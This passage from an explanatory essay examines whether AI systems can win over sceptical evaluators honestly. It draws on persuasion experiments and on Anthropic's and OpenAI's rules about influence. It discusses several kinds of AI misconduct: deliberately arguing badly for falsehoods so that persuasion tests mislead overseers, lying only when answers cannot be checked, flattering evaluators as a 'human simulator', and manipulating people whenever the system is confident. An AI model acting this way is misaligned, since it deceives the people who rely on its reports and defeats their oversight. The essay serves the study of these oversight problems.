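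The truth had an advantage mainly among people who were already confident. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Using a statistical model fitted to the results, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI adviser had an 83% chance of convincing people at 50 of the truth and an 82% chance of convincing them of a falsehood. At 90, the chances were 77% and 60%, so the adviser was 1.28 times as likely to succeed when arguing for the truth. This gap appeared because confidence made correct people much harder to persuade but had little effect on mistaken people.

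On this scale, zero means a guess between the two answers, so a confidence of 90 means giving the other answer about a 5% chance. These participants are therefore closer than the COVID-19 judges to the evaluator who disbelieves a surprising truth. The AI convinced most of the mistaken ones. At that rate, an honest reporter in the earlier example of 100 questions would lose only about two points of reward instead of six. But the same AI also talked 60% of equally confident people out of correct answers.

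The participants' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy to begin with, since 45% of the answers they gave with a confidence of 90 or more were wrong. They also had no financial reason to answer correctly. A physician whose 5% estimate rests on years of evidence might be less likely to change it in either direction.

The advantage also depended on conversation. In the third experiment, some participants received only a message stating which answer was correct. Among those who never learned whether their answers were right, these messages changed the minds of 25% of people when true and 32% when false. Conversations changed the minds of 81% when the answer argued for was true and 48% when it was false. A bare statement gives people no reasoning to check for mistakes. Participants who rated their own expertise highly were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were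 somewhat harder.

### Advocates who argue the false side badly

A persuasion ratio is useful only if the system tries as hard to argue for falsehoods as for truths. Suppose a system could convince 80% of evaluators when arguing for a truth and 60% when arguing for a falsehood, but it deliberately argues badly for falsehoods and convinces only 10%. Its ratio would appear to be 8 instead of 1.33, and an evaluator who started out 50% confident in a claim would become 89% confident when only 57% was justified.

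A model can also do this without any plan to cheat the test. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers conceded in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, but in only 1 of the 1,467 where they had to defend the truth. Nearly half of these concessions came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations. Excluding the concessions from the combined results slightly reduced the truth's advantage, to just short of statistical significance. Khan and colleagues had also seen models concede when defending falsehoods, and tried to limit this by assigning the most plausible wrong answers.

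Models may also argue better for what they already believe, whether or not it is true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They discarded any question where rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145. The models persuaded an AI judge more often when they argued for their own beliefs, both in debates and as single advocates.

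Another AI model then compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the writer's beliefs. It tended to rate the arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant, even though they persuaded fewer judges. Developers who checked only how well those arguments were written might therefore conclude that the writer had tried its best to argue for the false side.

These questions had no correct answers, so the results give no persuasion ratio. The judge also chose the same side of a question about 78% to 86% of the time, whichever models were arguing. The models may have seemed better at defending their beliefs partly because the judge already held the same beliefs. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own results. The true answer was also the one their AI adviser would normally have given, so it may have had an advantage because the adviser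 was arguing for its usual view. If so, the false answer would have the advantage on questions the adviser gets wrong.

The human advisers in the fourth experiment provide some evidence about honest mistakes, because they answered the questions themselves before learning which side to defend.

| Human adviser's own first answer | Convinced of the truth | Convinced of a falsehood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
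| Same as the assigned answer | 56% | 43% | 1.30 |
| Opposite to the assigned answer | 74% | 26% | 2.85 |

Advisers who defended a falsehood they had originally chosen convinced 43% of people, while those who had chosen the truth and then had to argue against it convinced only 26%. The numbers are small, but they are some evidence that a test that assigns someone a false side can underestimate how persuasive an honest mistake would be. This matters for the drug warning because a system misled by faulty hospital records would argue for the warning as sincerely as one that was right.

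One remedy is to train a copy of the system to win when it argues for falsehoods, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their sneaky prover. Overseers are then less likely to underestimate how persuasive the system can be because of a weak effort on the false side. But this training also produces the capable deceiver that makes Davidson's proposal risky, and the copy would not show how well the original system argues for falsehoods it sincerely believes.

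### Claims with no clear false counterpart

Some claims, such as true mathematical theorems, could not have been false, so nobody can ask how often a theorem's proof would convince people if the theorem were false. The Monty Hall problem avoids this difficulty because changing the host's rule changes the answer. For most theorems, developers would have to choose similar-looking false statements instead, such as the same theorem with a necessary condition removed.

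When developers choose the false theorems for the test, their choice affects the result. Suppose a system convinces 80% of mathematicians when it argues for true theorems, 10% when it argues for crudely false ones and 60% when it argues for subtly false ones. Its persuasion ratio is 8 if the developers use the crudely false theorems and 1.33 if they use the subtly false ones, even though its arguments for the true theorems are the same.

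The drugs in the warning could have been safe together, so the warning has a false counterpart. But developers can't observe a world in which those drugs are safe, so they have to test with other pairs whose effects are already known. Researchers probably know most about pairs with large effects, where a false warning is easiest to expose. The new warning rests on a faint pattern, which chance or a recording error can easily produce. If the ratio is 8 on the known pairs but 1.33 on faint patterns, evaluators who apply the 8 to the new warning will trust it far too much.

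### Trusting a track record

An evaluator can also ignore the argument and check how often the system has been right. Suppose it answers two-choice questions correctly 95% of the time, whichever answer is true. Its answer then has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19, which would raise the probability of a surprising claim from 5% to 50%.

A record of past disagreements would be more useful. If the system has contradicted firmly held beliefs 40 times and later evidence has supported it in 36 of them, a new contradiction of the same kind has about a 90% chance of being right. That figure already accounts for the evaluator's disbelief, because earlier evaluators also disbelieved the system. But the record takes a long time to build, since someone has to settle each disagreement.

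People don't learn a system's track record just by using it. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, some AI advisers defended the right answer in all of the first four conversations, and others defended the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often it changed their mind.

| Participants in the fifth conversation | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
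|---|---|---|
| Unsure, told the correct answers after each conversation | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right, told | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right, not told | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the correct answers trusted an unreliable adviser less, though it still persuaded most of the unsure ones. Those who got no feedback treated reliable and unreliable advisers about the same, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Unsure participants without feedback rated the unreliable advisers as wrong more often but still followed their advice. Trust in AI advisers usually started high and fell only when participants learned of mistakes. Evaluators would therefore need to see a system's record alongside the correct answers, instead of relying on their own impression of the system.

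Even when people learned that an adviser had misled them, they could not tell whether it had made mistakes or followed instructions to do so. In the first experiment, they rated both explanations about equally likely. The difference affects how much overseers can trust a system's track record, because an error-prone system may fail on easy and hard questions alike, while a deceptive one can choose when to fail.

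A good record can make a later falsehood more convincing. In the first experiment, an adviser was right four times, then argued for a falsehood with 24 participants and convinced 96% of them. In the third experiment, participants started the fifth conversation confident and right, and the adviser always argued against them. It changed the minds of 67% of those who knew it had been right four times, compared with 38% of those who had not been told.

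Longer test records make random errors easier to detect. A system that lied at random in one answer out of 100 would have about a 61% chance of answering 50 test questions without lying, but only a 1% chance with 500. But a system that lied only when nobody could check the answer would pass every test.

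## Whether an honest AI may use rhetoric and emotional appeal

A system with good evidence and a good record still has to decide how to present its case. Suppose the drug warning is right, and taking the two drugs together raises the risk of a fatal reaction from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, but the physician thinks there is only a 5% chance that this is true. The system could give her only the figures, or it could also use rhetoric, the art of persuasive speech, to make her take them seriously.

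The strictest view is that an AI should state its evidence plainly and that developers should keep it weak at persuasion. A moderate view also allows vivid examples, stories and emotional appeals when they are accurate and relevant. The most permissive view allows any technique that persuades, provided the conclusion is true and important. The table shows what each view would allow the AI to tell the physician.

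| Version | Example | Plain evidence | Fitting rhetoric | Whatever works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare data | "Fatal reactions: 2 per 1,000 patients on both drugs, 1 per 1,000 on either alone" | Yes | Yes | Only if it persuades her |
| Clear analogy | "If fires in your city doubled, most streets would still not see one" | Only to explain the data | Yes | Yes |
| Fitting appeal to fear | "If this is right, one more patient in every 1,000 will die" | No | Yes | Yes, even exaggerated |
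| Flattery | "A physician as careful as you will see what others missed" | No | No | Yes |

The analogy can correct a mistake in her reasoning. Suppose she has given both drugs to 200 patients and none has had a fatal reaction. That would happen about 82% of the time if the warning were false and 67% of the time if it were true, so her experience should lower her odds that the warning is true by less than a fifth. If she has been treating it as near proof that the drugs are safe, the comparison with fires may help her see why it isn't. But the comparison would work equally well for a false warning about a rare reaction, so it removes a bad reason for doubt without adding evidence that the warning is true.

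The appeal to fear is more relevant to what she should do than to what she should believe. At her estimate of 5%, the combination would cause an expected one additional death for every 20,000 patients. If another drug works as well, she may have reason to switch, or at least to order a check, even if she still thinks the warning is probably false. The possible deaths are not evidence that the warning is true, so an appeal to fear that raised her estimate above 5% would mislead her even if the danger were real.

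A compliment may be accurate too, but her carefulness has no bearing on whether the drugs are dangerous.

### Keeping AI weak at persuasion

The best argument for plain evidence is that it limits the damage from honest mistakes. An AI with good intentions could reach a wrong conclusion about ethics, for example, and argue for it so well that people adopted it permanently. If developers tried to improve a system's ethical reasoning by having philosophers grade its arguments, they would train it to write arguments that philosophers find convincing, whether or not the conclusions are right, because nobody has an answer key for most ethical questions.

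One proposal aims for AI that is unusually good at being correct and bad at persuading people of anything incorrect. Developers would keep training on human feedback, but penalize the system whenever people approved a provably wrong answer. This would reduce the reward for misleading arguments on questions with known answers. A system might still learn to recognize those questions, or to argue badly on them and well on others. The penalty also wouldn't apply in ethics, where the danger seems greatest.

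Evidence also has no single plain form. The system could tell the physician that the drugs double the risk of death, that they raise it by 0.1 percentage points, or that survival falls from 99.9% to 99.8%. All three are true, but they will probably leave her with different impressions. Developers could always require the absolute numbers, which would at least stop a system from choosing the most alarming version for each reader.

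Weak persuasion also does the most harm where the evaluator is most mistaken. In the earlier example of 100 questions, an honest reporter that could no longer change the evaluator's mind would score 90 instead of 94, while the human simulator would still score 100. Where developers can stop rewarding approval, that would be better than making systems more eloquent, as someone who favors plain evidence could argue, but on many questions they have no other reward to use.

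### Emotions that fit the facts

Aristotle gave the classic defense of rhetoric in the fourth century BC. In the *Rhetoric*, he argued that truth and justice naturally tend to win, so when they lose, the speakers who defended them badly are to blame. He added that some audiences can't follow a technical demonstration, so even exact knowledge won't persuade them. But he also criticized speakers who try to sway jurors by arousing anger, envy or pity, and compared this to bending a ruler before measuring with it.

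Whether an emotion distorts judgment depends on whether it suits the facts. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call an emotion fitting when its object has the features the emotion presents it as having and the emotion is about as strong as those features warrant. Fear of the drug combination is fitting if the combination is dangerous, and mild fear fits a small danger better than terror does. On this account, someone who reads about avoidable deaths and feels nothing has missed something. An appeal to fear can therefore help the physician respond to a reason she already has.

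A true story can still give the wrong impression of how likely a danger is. About 1 in 500 patients on both drugs die, but if the system describes one of them, the overseer may think such deaths are common. Giving the rate beside the story would help, though she may remember only the patient.

Defenders of plain evidence can also object that whether an emotion is fitting depends on the fact in dispute. The physician thinks there is probably no danger, so she will probably judge the appeal to fear unfitting, and a system that was sincerely wrong would make the same appeal just as confidently. Adding "if this is right" to the appeal partly answers this objection, because she can agree about how bad the deaths would be before she agrees that they will happen. But it doesn't help with emotions that presuppose the conclusion, such as anger at the company that makes the drugs.

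The experiments described earlier give little support to Aristotle's optimism about truth, because the AI advocates in them persuaded people of falsehoods nearly as often as truths. Giving honest systems better rhetorical techniques won't favor the truth unless those techniques are harder to use for a falsehood.

### Whatever works, when the system is wrong

The argument for using any effective method is that the stakes can be high. If patients are dying and a compliment would get the physician to stop prescribing the combination, a system that withholds it can seem to value its own moral purity above the patients' lives. Most people would forgive someone who exaggerated to get a stranger out of a burning building.

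A system that tries to manipulate only for true conclusions will in practice manipulate whenever it is confident, even when it is sincerely mistaken. Suppose evidence alone convinces 60% of evaluators when the system is right and 20% when it is wrong, while a system free to use any method convinces 90% in both cases. The table shows the results of 100 disagreements.

| How often the system is right | Evidence alone: true claims accepted, false claims accepted | Any method: true claims accepted, false claims accepted |
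|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 54, 2 | 81, 9 |
| 50 of 100 | 30, 10 | 45, 45 |

If accepting a falsehood does as much harm as accepting a truth does good, using any method of persuasion is worthwhile once the system is right in more than 70% of disagreements. A supporter could reasonably expect a very capable AI to be right that often.

But with a persuasion ratio of 1, the system would win evaluators' approval just as often if its accuracy dropped, so nobody could use their verdicts to check the accuracy that justified the manipulation.

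The four warnings also differ in how easily the physician can undo a mistake. Suppose the drugs are safe and the pattern came from records a hospital entered incorrectly. If she accepted the warning because of the data, she can change her mind when someone finds the error. If she accepted it because the system praised her judgment, correcting the records doesn't remove her reason for believing it, and admitting the mistake may feel like admitting that she didn't deserve the praise.

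### Whether facts or rhetoric change minds

An honest system would need rhetoric less if evidence alone could change firmly held beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their evidence for it, then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their mind with counterevidence tailored to what they had written. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of 128 sampled claims by the model as true.

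The model was also polite and patient, so rapport might have helped. In a 2025 follow-up, the researchers told the model to persuade people without facts or evidence, and most of the effect disappeared. Tailoring a message to someone's personality seems to matter less, though the results conflict. Akbulut and colleagues note that Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that such messages were significantly more persuasive, while the large study of political persuasion described earlier found only small effects from personalization.

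The averages conceal participants whom the evidence did not persuade. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report from their analysis of the 2024 study's published transcripts that resistance was central for the participants most invested in a theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as gullible or naive. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another was "not as quick to trust official government sources" as proof of transparency. These quotations don't show how common such resistance was, but more facts from the same sources are unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the speaker believes whatever it reads. Wardle and colleagues also warn that some of the people who did change their minds may have been deferring to the machine's authority instead of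 weighing its evidence.

If persuasion depends mostly on facts, a system that supplies many of them should be a strong persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers told every AI model to focus on providing information.

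The AI models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. The researchers also slowed one group of AI conversations to human speed and limited their messages to human length.

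| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

With both restrictions, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The restrictions cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. They also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell about half as much. Across all the human and AI groups in these two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from how much information it could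 deliver.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies they made fewer than five per conversation afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them.

In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening than on facts. These conversations changed opinions no more than the fact-based ones did. The persuaders chose their own approaches, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if they had switched. None of the AI models had instructions to rely on stories or emotion.

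In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The model's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, yet people also rated it above the canvassers for empathy and for stirring their emotions. A fact about a child's treatment may also be an emotional appeal. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who felt convinced may have rated the model highly on everything.

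These results suggest that an AI limited to plain evidence could still be persuasive. The model that concentrated on information out-argued world champions. To make it less persuasive, the researchers had to restrict how much it wrote and how fast. Those limits would presumably also hinder an honest AI that had to explain a complicated truth.

A preference for facts is also not a preference for truth. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each claim adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person, or whether people take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. If the length itself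 persuades them, a rapid list of 37 facts partly bypasses their reasoning, much as flattery does, even though it wouldn't break any rule against emotional language.

Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders. This is the more hopeful finding for an honest system facing a disbelieving evaluator. But the proposals had no correct answers, so the same skill might persuade people of a falsehood equally well. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

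### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Developers have started to write down which kinds of influence they want their models to use. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, comes close to the moderate view. It allows Claude to share evidence, give demonstrations and arguments, and appeal to emotion or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant". It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and even white lies. Claude could therefore give the physician the data, the analogy and the conditional appeal to fear, but not the flattery.

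The constitution also distinguishes between appealing to self-interest to influence what people do and using it to influence what they believe. Claude may point out that something would benefit a person, but may not use self-interest, such as a bribe, to convince them that a claim is true. The constitution doesn't state the same limit for emotional appeals, though the drug warning suggests they need one too.

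OpenAI's original Model Spec, its guide to how its models should behave, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (*Introducing the Model Spec*). Taken literally, this would have discouraged a model from correcting a mistaken physician. By February 2025, OpenAI had moved to a less strict principle, "Seek the truth together", which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as helping users make their own best decisions without steering them.

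The October 2025 version of OpenAI (2025) forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", for example through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to this rule in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, but both updates included minor edits that the notes don't describe.

Under OpenAI's rule, whether influence is acceptable depends on whose purpose it serves. The rule does not specifically permit or forbid emotional appeals. If the physician asks whether the drugs are safe together, a warning answers her question without serving a separate agenda. But under the same passage, the model should support people's explorations without trying to influence their conclusions, which is somewhat at odds with telling her that she is wrong. Anthropic says more explicitly that it wants Claude to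 disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and to hold well-calibrated views even where official scientific bodies take a different position.

The two companies' rules would also treat a surprising truth differently when a question has several possible answers. OpenAI tells its models to give each view attention in proportion to its level of acceptance and the evidence for it. Nobody has accepted the drug warning yet, so its lack of acceptance would count against it even if the evidence were strong.

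Publishing rules for AI models doesn't guarantee that the models will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against principles published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using other AI models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's principles but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. These results may not hold for newer models.

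### Describing the influence openly

One test might separate the four warnings without settling whether the drugs are dangerous. The system would tell the physician how it was trying to influence her, and she would see whether the warning still swayed her. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test for politics in 1795, when he argued that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only in secret.

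The test gives sensible results in easy cases. An AI can say "I am showing you these figures because they are the best evidence I have" without making the figures less convincing. Saying "I compared this to fires in a city because your 200 patients are too few to reveal the danger" makes the analogy clearer. But saying "I praised your judgment so that you would agree with me" would ruin the compliment.

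Anthropic uses a related idea when it defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. This definition depends on whether a person would object to the influence, rather than whether it would still work once they understood it. The physician, for example, might object to a guilt trip and still feel guilty.

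Some bad influence passes the test because it keeps working after people know about it. The system could announce that it will list 37 facts because long lists impress people, and she might still be impressed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found messages were no less persuasive when labeled as AI-written. Because the label disclosed the author and not the technique, this is only weak evidence that disclosure alone protects people less than one might hope. A careful argument from faulty records would also pass, since the system would have nothing to hide.

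Some honest influence works less well when the speaker discloses it. Anthropic gives the example of a person whose pet died of an illness that someone might have caught in time. Claude should not claim that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. These points are honest, but adding "I chose these points to comfort you" would make them less comforting. Disclosure could also weaken the drug warning. If the system began, "Most experts disagree with me, and I am trying to change your mind", the physician might stop reading before she reached the evidence.

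In training, this second kind of failure would add to the honest reporter's disadvantage. Suppose developers rewarded only the approval that remained after disclosure, and the disclosure made the honest reporter lose one of the four disagreements it would otherwise have won. Its score on the 100 questions would fall from 94 to 93. A human simulator doesn't try to change the evaluator's mind, so it would appear to have nothing to disclose and would keep all 100 points.

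To make the test fair, developers would also have to apply it to answers that agree with the evaluator. A human simulator would then have to disclose, "I gave this answer because you already believe it", and few evaluators would approve the answer after reading that. But developers would need a way to make the system report truthfully why it chose the answer, because a human simulator would otherwise report whatever reason the evaluator found most believable.
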